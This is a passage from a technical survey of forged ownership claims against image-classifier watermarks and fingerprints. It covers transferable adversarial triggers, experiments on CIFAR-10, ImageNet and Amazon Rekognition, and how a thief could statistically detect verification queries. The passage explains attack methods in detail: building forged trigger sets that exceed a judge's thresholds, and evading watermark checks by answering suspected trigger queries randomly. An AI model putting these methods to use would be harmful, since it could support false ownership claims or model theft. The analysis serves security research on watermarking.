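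Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to the data. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class quite well but that a small change can destroy or imitate. A network trained for accuracy would tend to use these patterns because they help it classify correctly. Two networks trained on similar photographs would then learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that imitates the pattern for "airplane" would mislead both. This explanation fits the forger's situation well, because the forger has only similar data to work with.

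Recent evidence suggests that data and architecture both matter, to degrees that depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared pairs of detectors for manipulated images. Transfer depended more on a shared backbone (the main network that extracts features) with one attack method, and more on shared pretraining and training data with another. The study did not measure gradients or internal representations, so explanations for these results remain interpretations. According to the paper, a low transfer rate does not prove that the target is robust, since the attacker may have used a poorly matched source. A suspect who survives one accuser's trigger set is therefore not protected against the next accuser, who may have started from a more similar model.

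Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why similar data should lead to similar weaknesses in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network represents concepts as directions in its internal space, and it often has more concepts than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Seven directions in a plane, for example, cannot all be at right angles to each other, so increasing the evidence for one class also changes the scores of other classes. An attacker can combine many of these side effects to change the network's answer.

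They first tested this on small artificial networks that had to name the class with the most evidence in the input. This let them compute the right answer after any perturbation. In such a network the most effective change δ for turning class j into class k is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions that stand for the two classes. This is the same rule that the accuser used on the ships, with the weight of each input value now traced back to the arrangement of the classes. Perturbations found by ordinary gradient search matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The formula depends only on how the directions lie relative to each other. Two networks whose arrangements differ by a rotation have the same weak spots, even if their internal weights look nothing alike.

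Stevinson and colleagues then varied the training data and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, each training run produced a different arrangement of the classes, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes appeared in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, nearly every run produced the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

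The support from image classifiers is less direct. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged the ten classes in similar ways, with "cat" near "dog" and a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 between runs. That could explain why different models give the same wrong label. Liu and colleagues noticed that their CIFAR-10 models mostly chose the same wrong class, one close to the true class, while their ImageNet models often chose different ones. However, when Stevinson and colleagues used a two-dimensional bottleneck for the ten classes, the arrangement of classes predicted the effect of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the networks classified only 59% of images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson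 and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for a similar position using different evidence. In toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet-18, the study could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because no method existed for controlling superposition directly in a real network. The causal claim that matters most for transfer, that superposition affects robustness, therefore still rests on toy models.

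An accuser can choose a source model whose examples transfer well without knowing which explanation is right. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared source models with and without adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images to resist them. The adversarially trained models covered 36 architectures, and examples made on them transferred significantly better. Since the accuser trains the source model, they can use adversarial training.

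Transfer is far from certain for any single image. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found that people often overstate the practical danger of transfer and that it is hardly ever possible to predict whether a particular example will fool an unseen model. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has one chance with one image, but less so for an accuser with 100 triggers, who only needs enough of them to work. If each trigger had a 70% chance of transferring, independently of the others, more than 50 would almost certainly transfer. But the triggers are not independent, because they all come from the same source and stand-in models. If the suspect's model differs a lot from those, many triggers will fail together.

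### How close honest schemes come

Some honest owners also search for adversarial examples that transfer, because a thief rarely keeps a stolen model unchanged, and a trigger that works only on the exact source model would be useless after a little retraining. The difficulty is to make triggers that transfer to stolen copies but not to independent models.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, made this the explicit goal. Their method is a fingerprint, which means that the owner derives the triggers from a finished model instead of training the model on them. The owner trains two groups of models. One group imitates the source model by learning from its answers, as a thief would, and the other learns independently from the true labels. An example is conferrable if it misleads the first group but not the second. The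 score is a product:

conferrability = (share of copies misled) × (1 − share of independent models misled)

An example that misleads 90% of the copies and 20% of the independent models scores 0.72, while one that misleads 90% of both scores 0.09. The search also clips every image to a max-norm ball, as the forger does.

Written in a simplified form, with y as the assigned wrong label, the honest search and the forged one differ mainly in a sign:

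honest: minimise Σ L(copy(x̂), y) − Σ L(independent(x̂), y)

forged: minimise L(source(x̂), y) + Σ L(independent(x̂), y)

An honest owner wants the loss on independent models to be high, so that they do not give the assigned label. Liu and colleagues point out that an accuser can omit this condition, and the examples will then transfer to independent models as well. To make them transfer better, the accuser adds the loss on independent models back with the opposite sign, so that it is kept low. Liu and colleagues took the idea of using several models from Lukas and colleagues.

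Even with the condition in place, independent models can give the assigned label for some triggers. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the method for CIFAR-10 and made an honest trigger set, the highest-scoring independent model gave the assigned label for 28% of the triggers, and the lowest-scoring copy of the source model gave it for 87%.

*High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (2021) criticized earlier work for often overlooking the risk of claiming unrelated models by mistake. Its method is designed for low transferability to other models, and it adds random noise to the network's weights during the trigger search so that the triggers keep working on pruned copies. The search need not start from realistic data, which makes the method hard to combine with a requirement that each trigger lie close to an ordinary photograph.

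Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, find transferable triggers by filtering random candidates instead of optimising them. They blend two photographs from different classes in random proportions and keep the blend only if the source model assigns it to a third class. They then create proxy copies, usually 64, by adding random noise to the source model's weights, and discard the blend unless every copy assigns it to the same class as the source model does. The owner doesn't have to train anything beyond the source model.

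On CIFAR-10, stolen models trained to imitate the source model gave the assigned label for 74 to 85% of the triggers on average, depending on the method of theft. Independent models of five other architectures did so for 53 to 58%, although nobody had tried to fool them. With the 50% threshold from the earlier example, a judge would have wrongly found all five kinds of model to be stolen, even though the trigger set was honest. Models trained on photographs of house numbers scored only 13 to 14%, close to chance, which again suggests that similar training data accounts for much of the overlap. Pautov and colleagues describe a stricter selection that also rejects any blend on which models outside the proxy group agree with the source model. This is a form of Lukas and colleagues' second condition, and a forger can skip it just as easily.

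*Echoes of Ownership* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents the honest scheme whose mechanics most resemble the forgery's. It protects multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The owner starts from an ordinary photograph and takes 1,000 signed gradient steps, clipped at 16/255, until the model answers an odd question with a prearranged phrase. For example, when asked "Detecting copyright.", it should reply "ICLR Conference." During the search, the owner also trains a second copy of the model to resist that reply, imitating the changes a thief's retraining would cause. The search also moves the model's internal representation of the image towards that of the phrase, because this part of a model tends to stay stable during retraining.

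Triggers made on LLaVA-1.5 produced the right phrase in retrained copies 30 to 79% of the time, depending on the task the thief had retrained the copy for. On four models not derived from LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 0%. Signed steps inside a ball of 16/255 therefore do not lead to false claims by themselves. But Xia and colleagues aimed at one exact phrase among countless possible replies, whereas an image classifier has only ten possible answers, so two classifiers are much more likely to give the same wrong one. They also searched only on LLaVA-1.5 and altered versions of it, so the 0% is little evidence about a forger who adds unrelated models to the sum, as Liu and colleagues' accuser does.

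## How often do forged trigger sets succeed?

Liu and colleagues tested their forgery on models they had trained themselves and on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features in uploaded pictures. In every setting, the forged triggers scored above the threshold they consider realistic for a judge. For the blind watermark, though, the outcome depends heavily on the judge's threshold, and they left out a test directly relevant to indistinguishability.

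### How the experiments worked

For CIFAR-10, they split the photographs into two non-overlapping sets. They trained the accuser's source model, a wide residual network, on one set and the suspect's model, a ResNet-34, on the other. The source model classified 89.3% of ordinary images correctly, and the suspect's model 86.3%. Li and colleagues got 94.8% from an unmarked ResNet-34, so the suspect's model was probably weaker than one a company would sell.

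The second dataset consisted of ten ImageNet classes, again split in two. The source model was a ResNet-18 (82.0% accuracy) and the suspect's model was a VGG-13 (85.9%). On both datasets, Liu and colleagues also tried two setups in which the suspect's model was more similar to the source model. In one, the models had the same design but different training photographs. In the other, they had different designs but the same photographs.

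Each forged trigger set contained 100 images, with ε set to 16. The source model gave nearly all the images their assigned labels. The scores are averages over five runs.

To find the thresholds, Liu and colleagues acted as the judge and made honest trigger sets by the published method. They call the three kinds of threshold independent (the highest score of an independent model), extracted (the lowest score of a copy) and mixed (the average over both groups). They made the copies by fine-tuning the source model for five passes over its training images, using the source model's answers as labels. They chose this method because it changes a model very little, so the copies score high and the threshold is hard for a forger to reach. In their reported numbers, the mixed threshold lies halfway between the other two.

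These are the results for the blind watermark:

| Dataset | Suspect's model compared with source model | Forged trigger accuracy | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Different design, different data | 94.3% | 23% | 61.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same design, different data | 98.0% | 23% | 61.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Different design, same data | 99.0% | 23% | 61.5% | 100% |
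| ImageNet, ten classes | Different design, different data | 72.6% | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Same design, different data | 93.7% | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Different design, same data | 84.6% | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| Faces (Rekognition) | Unknown design and data | 68.4% | 55% | 55.5% | 56% |

All seven scores exceed the mixed threshold, but they are average trigger accuracies, not the share of claims that succeed. The difference hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where 94.3% is so far above the 61.5% threshold that almost any forged set would pass. The margin is smaller in the hardest ImageNet case. If each trigger worked independently with a probability of 72.6%, a set of 100 would score at or below the 65% threshold about 6% of the time. The real failure rate may well be higher, since triggers from the same source tend to fail together, and five runs are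 too few to measure it.

A closer match between the models always helped the accuser, but the kind of match that helped more depended on the dataset. Forgery worked slightly better on CIFAR-10 when the models shared photographs than when they shared a design, while on ImageNet a shared design was clearly more helpful.

The blind watermark requires random labels, whereas the forger in these tests used whichever wrong label the search produced. Forgery also worked when Liu and colleagues aimed for particular labels with two other watermarks, reaching 69.3 to 100% on CIFAR-10, 87.6 to 97.0% on ImageNet and 68.0% on Rekognition. All of these figures would exceed the blind watermark's mixed thresholds too.

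On ImageNet, targeted examples transferred better than untargeted ones in all three cases, which is surprising because they usually transfer less well. Without a target, the ImageNet models' predictions often shifted towards different wrong classes, whereas a fixed target pushes all the stand-in models towards the same class.

### The Rekognition test

The test on Rekognition most closely resembles a real dispute. Liu and colleagues knew neither the design of Amazon's model nor its training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, added only two stand-in models, and sent the resulting triggers to the service. In the five examples they print, Rekognition classified the person in the original photograph as a woman with at least 99.8% confidence, and the person in the altered version as a man with 88.3% to 99.9% confidence.

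They also considered whether Rekognition might have learned from CelebA itself, which would make it less independent than they assumed. They checked using dataset inference, which tests for signs that a model learned from particular images, and found an effect size of zero. The test's errors tend to be false positives, so this result is fairly good evidence that the two training sets did not overlap.

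Forgery is easier in one respect when a task has only two labels, because a model that misclassifies a face can only give the assigned label. Two models therefore cannot make different mistakes on the same picture.

Liu and colleagues write that false claims pass even the extracted threshold for every scheme except the blind watermark, but two of their scores do not fit this. On CIFAR-10, when the suspect's model differed in both design and data, the forgery scored only 69.3% against an extracted threshold of 76% for DAWN, a watermark that gives wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries. On Rekognition, the forged triggers for the blind watermark scored 68.4% against an extracted threshold of 56%, which Liu and colleagues mark as a success in their table. The forgery succeeded there mostly because the watermark is weak. With honest triggers on the face data, the highest-scoring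 independent model reached 55% and the lowest-scoring stolen copy 56%, so the watermark is close to useless on that dataset even when nobody forges triggers.

It is unclear why independent models scored so high on honest triggers. A model that classifies nearly every face correctly should seldom mislabel a slightly altered one. Perhaps the random labels, drawn from only two classes, matched the true class about half the time, although Liu and colleagues' formula should not count such matches. The Rekognition result is more convincing for Adi and colleagues' abstract-image watermark, where independent models reached at most 25.7%, copies reached at least 59%, and the forged triggers still scored higher than both.

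### What a 100% threshold would cost

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the extracted threshold of 100% stops the forgery. But Liu and colleagues' rule requires a model's score to be higher than the threshold, and no score can be higher than 100%, so no accuser could win, even against an exact copy. Li and colleagues' measurements show that an honest owner would still have trouble winning if the judge relaxed the rule to accept a perfect score.

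They marked five networks with the blind watermark, then fine-tuned each on 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images it had not been trained on, as a thief with a little new data might. Trigger accuracy changed as follows.

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 95.75% | 92.50% | 90.00% |
| VGG-16 | 96.50% | 95.50% | 95.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.00% | 92.00% | 87.50% |
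| ResNet-34 | 93.40% | 90.70% | 84.75% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 91.75% | 90.75% | 87.00% |

Li and colleagues took these numbers as a sign of robustness, since the watermark lost at most 9.5 points. Under a 100% threshold, the judge would not identify any of these fine-tuned copies as stolen. The owner's claim would already fail when the judge ran the trigger set through the source model, because none of the five networks had a perfect score before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' source models did score near 100%, which shows that an owner can train for a high score, but the owner can't control a thief's later fine-tuning.

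On CIFAR-10, there seems to be no cut-off between 61.5% and 100% that reliably separates stolen models from forgeries. The forged triggers scored 94.3 to 99.0% on models that nobody stole, while four of the five fine-tuned copies ended at 90% or below. Any threshold low enough to catch the stolen ResNet-34 at 84.75% would also accept all three forgeries. These figures come from two sets of experiments with different networks and training data, so they could shift in a direct comparison. But the lowest forgery score would have to drop almost ten points to match the ResNet-34's.

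The hardest ImageNet case leaves more room to set a threshold. A threshold of 80%, for example, would reject the forgery at 72.6% but not those at 84.6% and 93.7%. Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on ImageNet.

### A smaller ball or a weaker source model

Liu and colleagues repeated the forgery with different values of ε, the bound on the perturbation. Trigger accuracy rose roughly with ε and levelled off once accuracy was high. Some levelling off is expected, because triggers that already work can't raise the accuracy further. They chose ε = 16 as a compromise between effectiveness and visibility.

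Allowing only a smaller ball would therefore make forgery harder, but how much harder depends on how far the forger was above the threshold. On CIFAR-10, a forger could lose a third of the working triggers and still exceed 61.5%. In the hardest ImageNet case, losing a little more than a tenth of them would make the claim fail.

By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a larger ε made the attack stronger on the source model but did not improve transfer to other models. This attack looked for a single perturbation that would push many images towards one chosen class, whereas Liu and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for every photograph and used up to ten stand-in models. A larger ball may help mainly when the perturbation has to work on several models at once. With few models, the attack could use the extra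 room to exploit peculiarities of the source model that others do not share. Neither experiment tests this explanation, so a judge should not assume that transfer falls steadily as the ball shrinks.

The accuser's own model (the source model) can be much less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to exceed the mixed thresholds of all schemes against a suspect's model with 86.3%. On ImageNet, a source model with 71.3% accuracy was enough against one with 85.9%. Source models with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on ImageNet also exceeded most of the extracted thresholds, but not the blind watermark's.

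An accuser therefore does not need a valuable model. A suspect could argue that a thief would be unlikely to start from a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, and a sensible judge might agree, but the formal procedure compares only the answers on the trigger set. Liu and colleagues report accuracy only for the source model, so it is unclear whether the forgery would work as well if the stand-in models were equally poor.

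Forging a trigger set also takes little compute. On one graphics card, the search for 100 CIFAR-10 triggers took 13.6 minutes and training the ten stand-in models took 18 minutes each, a total of a little over three hours, not counting the source model. The Rekognition triggers took about two and a half hours, counted the same way. An accuser can reuse the same trigger set against any number of later models for the same task.

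### The missing detector test

In the results table, the blind watermark has exactly the same forged scores as the abstract-image watermark and the fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of untargeted adversarial examples for all three, and only the thresholds differ. Their code documentation confirms this by listing a single experiment for the three schemes.

This is harmless for abstract images, because that scheme never required triggers to look like anything in particular. The blind watermark required triggers that look like ordinary data, which is why its encoder trained against a discriminator. Liu and colleagues print pairs of original and altered pictures whose content is easy to recognise, but they report no test of the forged triggers against the blind watermark's discriminator or any trained detector. The experiments listed with the code do not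 include one either.

Their results therefore support only the conclusion that a forger can satisfy the distance limit and obtain the assigned labels from models that nobody stole. The scores in the table don't measure whether the same images would pass for the output of an honest encoder. This omission does not affect the procedure as Liu and colleagues define it, because their judge runs no detector. But it does mean that the forgery doesn't prove the original requirement, that triggers follow nearly the same distribution as ordinary data, to be worthless.

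The evidence on the blind watermark is also thinner than the paper's general claim suggests. Liu and colleagues' conference slides on the work give results for four other schemes but not for this one.

### Later work on false claims

No later study appears to have repeated the forgery against the blind watermark. The closest follow-up, *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), made false claims against three fingerprinting methods of another type. These methods compare two models' outputs on a set of test images and treat the models as related if the outputs are similar enough. The comparison doesn't require wrong answers, so Shao and colleagues aimed for correct ones instead. They altered photographs in a single gradient step to make them unusually easy, so that independent models would all classify them correctly and with high confidence.

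The effect varied by method. With ModelDiff, on photographs of dogs, the measured distance between the source model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Genuine copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models now measured closer to the source than the average copy did. With Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, while genuine copies averaged 0.095. Shao and colleagues count this as a success too, but it is one only if the judge's threshold is loose enough to include copies that are further away than average. A judge who wants to catch most thieves would need such a threshold.

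They also measured how often fingerprinting methods wrongly identify independent models as stolen when nobody is cheating. IPGuard, which uses adversarial examples near the boundary between two classes, did so in 30.6% of 144 cases. MetaV, an extension of Lukas and colleagues' method, did so in 4.8%. A false alarm rate as high as IPGuard's would be unacceptable in court even before a forger attacked the scheme.

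### Transfer rates at fixed bounds

Researchers studying adversarial examples in general have tested a wider range of target models than Liu and colleagues did. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and a bound of 16/255 and, unless they state otherwise, made the examples on a single ResNet-50. For three of the attacks, the table gives the share of examples that each target model misclassified. I-FGSM is the signed-step search that Liu and colleagues used. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones, and GRA is a stronger method from the same family.

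| Target model | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 53.4% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 81.9% |
| Swin (transformer) | 15.7% | 28.1% | 70.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 7.5% | 14.5% | 46.3% |

The first column looks hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' success rates at the same bound. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of stand-in models. Liu and colleagues used eight for ImageNet, while Wang and colleagues made these examples on one network. Wang and colleagues also stopped after 10 steps instead of 100, which may have contributed. A forger who ran the plain search on a single ResNet-50 would be very unlikely to reach a 65% threshold on any of the other networks in the table.

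The better method, GRA, is much worse for the suspect. It fooled three conventional networks more than 80% of the time without any stand-ins, and Liu and colleagues point out that their attack can incorporate any such improvement. However, these rates overstate how often a false claim would succeed, because Wang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, while a forger needs the assigned one. ImageNet has many classes, so two models can easily give different wrong answers.

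In the last two rows, transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were consistently harder to fool with inputs crafted on a ResNet. This matters for how far Liu and colleagues' results generalise, because the suspect models they trained were all conventional convolutional networks, like their source models, and the design of Rekognition is unknown. A suspect with a transformer might be safer from the forgeries they tested, at least until an accuser includes transformers among the stand-ins. Defences such as adversarial training can also help. Adversarially training the suspect's model cut the forged trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 32.5%.

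At the smaller bound of 8/255, *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a success rate of 70.79% on CIFAR-10. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 55.43% with up to 150,000 queries to the target model. Attacks therefore still succeed often when the bound is halved, but an attacker who can query the target has an advantage over a forger, who must commit to the triggers before the target exists.

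That protection depends on the suspect having a dated record of the model, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with one. Without such a record, a judge cannot tell whether the accuser's commitment came first. The accuser can then query the finished model until enough triggers work on it, so the triggers do not have to transfer.

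## Does staying inside a small norm ball make an input indistinguishable?

Forged triggers and many honest ones can stay within 16 brightness levels of an ordinary photograph. That limit applies to the difference between a trigger and its original image, but a thief who wants to filter out triggers never sees the original. The thief sees a stream of queries and has to tell the owner's from the customers'. How well the thief can do this depends on how triggers as a group differ from ordinary data, and on what the thief knows and can compute.

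### The guessing game

Cryptographers define indistinguishability through a game, which Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, apply to watermarks. A sender tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result b, draws either an ordinary input or a trigger. A test C receives only the input x and guesses the result. Its distinguishing advantage is the number γ in

P[C(x) = b] = 1/2 + γ

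An advantage of 0 means the test does no better than guessing, and 0.5 means it is always right. Two sources of data are γ-indistinguishable for tests of size S if no test of that size has an advantage above γ. Size is the number of logic gates a test needs, so S limits the thief's computing power.

Measuring a detector's accuracy on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary images amounts to playing this game with one test. Lee and colleagues' autoencoders correctly classified 89.4% of the images for the blind watermark on CIFAR-10, an advantage of 0.394. High accuracy disproves indistinguishability, but low accuracy shows only that this test failed, because no experiment can try every test.

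Most of the measures that researchers report for triggers establish much less than a small distinguishing advantage would.

| Measure | What a good result establishes | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | No value moved more than ε from a given original | No observer at all |
| Euclidean distance | The squared changes add up to little | No observer at all |
| Structural similarity | Each patch kept its brightness, contrast and pattern | A fixed formula |
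| Learned perceptual similarity | A fixed network's internal features barely changed | That network, as a stand-in for people |
| Human judgement | People did not pick out the triggers | Those people, under those viewing conditions |
| AUC of a trained detector | The detector ranks triggers and ordinary inputs alike | That detector, one query at a time |
| Two-sample test | Two batches show no clear difference in some statistic | That statistic, at that sample size |
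| Distinguishing advantage | No test of a stated size does much better than chance | Every test of that size |

### A faint pattern that a machine finds at once

Suppose an owner adds the same secret pattern to every photograph, raising some of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 levels and lowering the others by 2. No one would see the pattern, and every trigger lies far inside a ball of radius 16. A thief who knows the pattern can estimate each value from its neighbours and subtract the estimate. Assume this leaves the pattern plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels. The thief then multiplies each remaining value by +1 or −1, following the pattern, and adds the products.

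For an ordinary photograph the sum is around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 × √3,072, or 554. For a trigger every value contributes 2 more, which shifts the sum by 6,144:

separation = (2 × 3,072) / (10 × √3,072) = 11.1 standard deviations

With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the thief misjudges about one image in 66 million. A pattern of ±1, the smallest change such an image can hold, still gives a separation of 5.5 and an error rate of 0.3%. The separation grows with the square root of the number of values in the image.

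In this model, the separation depends on the Euclidean length of the pattern divided by the noise. The ±2 pattern has a length of 111, while a ball of radius 16 allows a length of up to 887. To keep the separation to 0.5, the owner would have to limit the length to 5, which is enough to change 25 values by one level each.

A thief who doesn't know the pattern in advance can estimate it by obtaining 100 triggers and averaging what is left of them after the subtraction. Averaging reduces the noise from 10 levels to 1 while the pattern stays at 2, so the average has the right sign at 98% of the positions.

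If the owner draws a new random pattern for every photograph, the thief can't find a shared pattern by averaging, but can still check whether an image is slightly noisier than it should be. This check gives a separation of 1.6 if all photographs are equally noisy, and only 0.2 if their noise level typically varies by 10%. Nearly all of the separation is then gone, even though the triggers are exactly as far from their originals as before. The blind watermark is somewhere between these two cases, because its distortion differs between photographs but comes from a single encoder.

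### Ordinary photographs outside the ball

A fresh photograph from the same source as the ordinary data has a distinguishing advantage of zero by definition, since no test of the input could tell it apart from that data. It is still far from every photograph the accuser already has. To lie within 16 levels of one of them, it would have to be that close at each of the 3,072 positions. Even if only 200 of these comparisons were independent, and each had an even chance of being within 16 levels, the chance that all were would be about one in 10⁶⁰. A judge could count the photograph as its own original, but any photograph is at distance zero from itself.

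Changes that people hardly notice can also take an image out of the ball. Moving a picture up by one pixel may change a value on the border between a black roof and a white sky by more than 200 levels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives such a shift as an example of an invisible change that falls outside the ball, and noise on a smooth, clean surface as an example of a visible change that stays inside it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a norm treats all pixels alike, although people care more about edges and salient regions. For human perception, then, closeness in a norm may be "neither necessary nor sufficient", as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) puts it.

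### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm of this family matches human sight. For a change r, the p-norm is

‖r‖ₚ = (Σ |rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where p = 2 gives Euclidean distance and an ever larger p approaches the maximum distance. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they just noticed it. If people judged by some p-norm, they would notice every kind of change at the same distance.

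The 42 participants who passed the attention checks typically noticed a change to a small rectangle on the cat at 35 levels, and a change to a much larger square at 12. A limit of 16 levels would therefore hide the first change from most of them but not the second. Another comparison always changed 288 red values. People noticed the change at 62 levels when the values were scattered over the picture, but at 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. At equal strength, these two changes have the same size under every p-norm, so the result counts against every p-norm as a measure of visibility.

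Structural similarity and the features of an image classifier did not fit the participants' judgements either. The 3-norm came closest, but it still varied a good deal. Of the 32 papers Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 had used pixel norms, and half of those did so because other papers had. The participants knew the original and were looking for a change, so an inspector who sees only the query would probably notice less.

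The visibility of a 16-level perturbation depends heavily on the method that produced it. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks on models that describe pictures. All 40 had perturbations of up to 16 levels, but the participants believed that half were clean and had to choose the 20 most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the other two. Because everyone had to choose exactly half the images, these percentages can be used to rank the attacks but are not detection rates.

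A second study in the same paper included clean images. At 16 levels, participants correctly identified 42% of the perturbed images and 98% of the clean ones. At 8 levels, the figures were 27.4% and 93.1%. The paper stresses that 58% of the perturbed images passed at 16 levels. In the guessing game, however, participants were right 70% of the time at that level, an advantage of 0.20, and their advantage at 8 levels was 0.10. At 16 levels, a participant would flag about 42 of 100 triggers but only about 2 of 100 ordinary images, so anyone who looked at a whole batch would have little doubt about which kind it was.

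Other studies report different thresholds for visibility. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers viewing photographs of faces performed at chance when the bound was 4 levels and were right 60.8% of the time when it was 8. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) concludes from its own trials that changes of 8 levels are too noticeable to people to count as successful attacks. The studies used different pictures, tasks and perturbation methods, and no single ε seems to mark the point where people stop noticing.

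People may also react to changes they could not point out. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two versions of a photograph, each altered by at most 2 levels towards a different class, and asked which looked more like a given class, such as a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards that class 52% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance. A neural network that was not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. This suggests that a machine can get much more information from the same small changes than people can, though the experiment did not ask anyone to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones.

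### Similarity scores as a substitute for people

Pixel distances match human perception poorly, so many researchers use a learned score called LPIPS. It passes the two images through a fixed neural network and compares their internal features layer by layer, using weights fitted to human judgements. According to *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022), LPIPS correlates better with human perception than pixel distances.

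*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports structural similarity and LPIPS. For identical images, structural similarity is 1 and LPIPS is 0.

| Bound | Structural similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Structural similarity has already dropped substantially at 16/255, the usual bound in work on forged triggers. *RAID* avoids calling any of its perturbations imperceptible, because the scores measure distortion, not whether people see it.

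A learned similarity score such as LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can fool it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations often reverse which of two images a metric rates as closer to a third, while human opinion stays the same. If a judge set a limit on LPIPS, a dishonest accuser could search for a trigger that satisfies it.

Similarity scores also don't measure whether a thief's detector can identify the triggers. Yang and colleagues name both manual inspection and trained classifiers as threats, and conclude that triggers must be visually indistinguishable from clean images. They show that the changes made by their compressed triggers remain invisible even after threefold magnification. This addresses manual inspection, but a classifier could detect changes that people can't see.

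### From one query to a hundred

AUC measures detection directly, but only for single queries. The owner has to send many triggers to verify the watermark, so an attacker can combine weak evidence across queries, even with the AUC of 0.65 that Li and colleagues reported for their stronger detector.

Suppose the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary images and one for triggers, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

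AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to d = 0.545. If the thief adds the scores of n independent queries, the distance between the centres grows n-fold but the spread only by √n, so the separation becomes d√n. The last column of the table shows how often the thief would be right in the guessing game, given a batch that consists either entirely of triggers or entirely of ordinary images.

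| Queries scored together | Separation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 60.7% |
| 10 | 1.72 | 80.6% |
| 25 | 2.72 | 91.3% |
| 100 | 5.45 | 99.7% |

For this reason Głuch and colleagues define undetectability for all queries together. A thief who holds the marked model should have only a small advantage in telling the owner's set of queries from an equally large set of ordinary ones.

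The thief can decide after 25 of the 100 queries whether they come from the owner, and if so answer the remaining 75 with random classes. On a ten-class task, even if the model gave the assigned label for all of the first 25, the owner would measure a trigger accuracy of about 33%, well below a decision threshold of 50%. But nearly 9% of honest customers would also start getting random answers. If the thief limits this to 1% of them, the chance of catching the owner after 25 queries falls to about 65%.

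Real queries are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because one customer's pictures tend to resemble each other and so have correlated scores. If every pair of scores in a batch has a correlation of 0.1, the separation after 100 queries is 1.65 instead of 5.45, and the thief is correct about 80% of the time.

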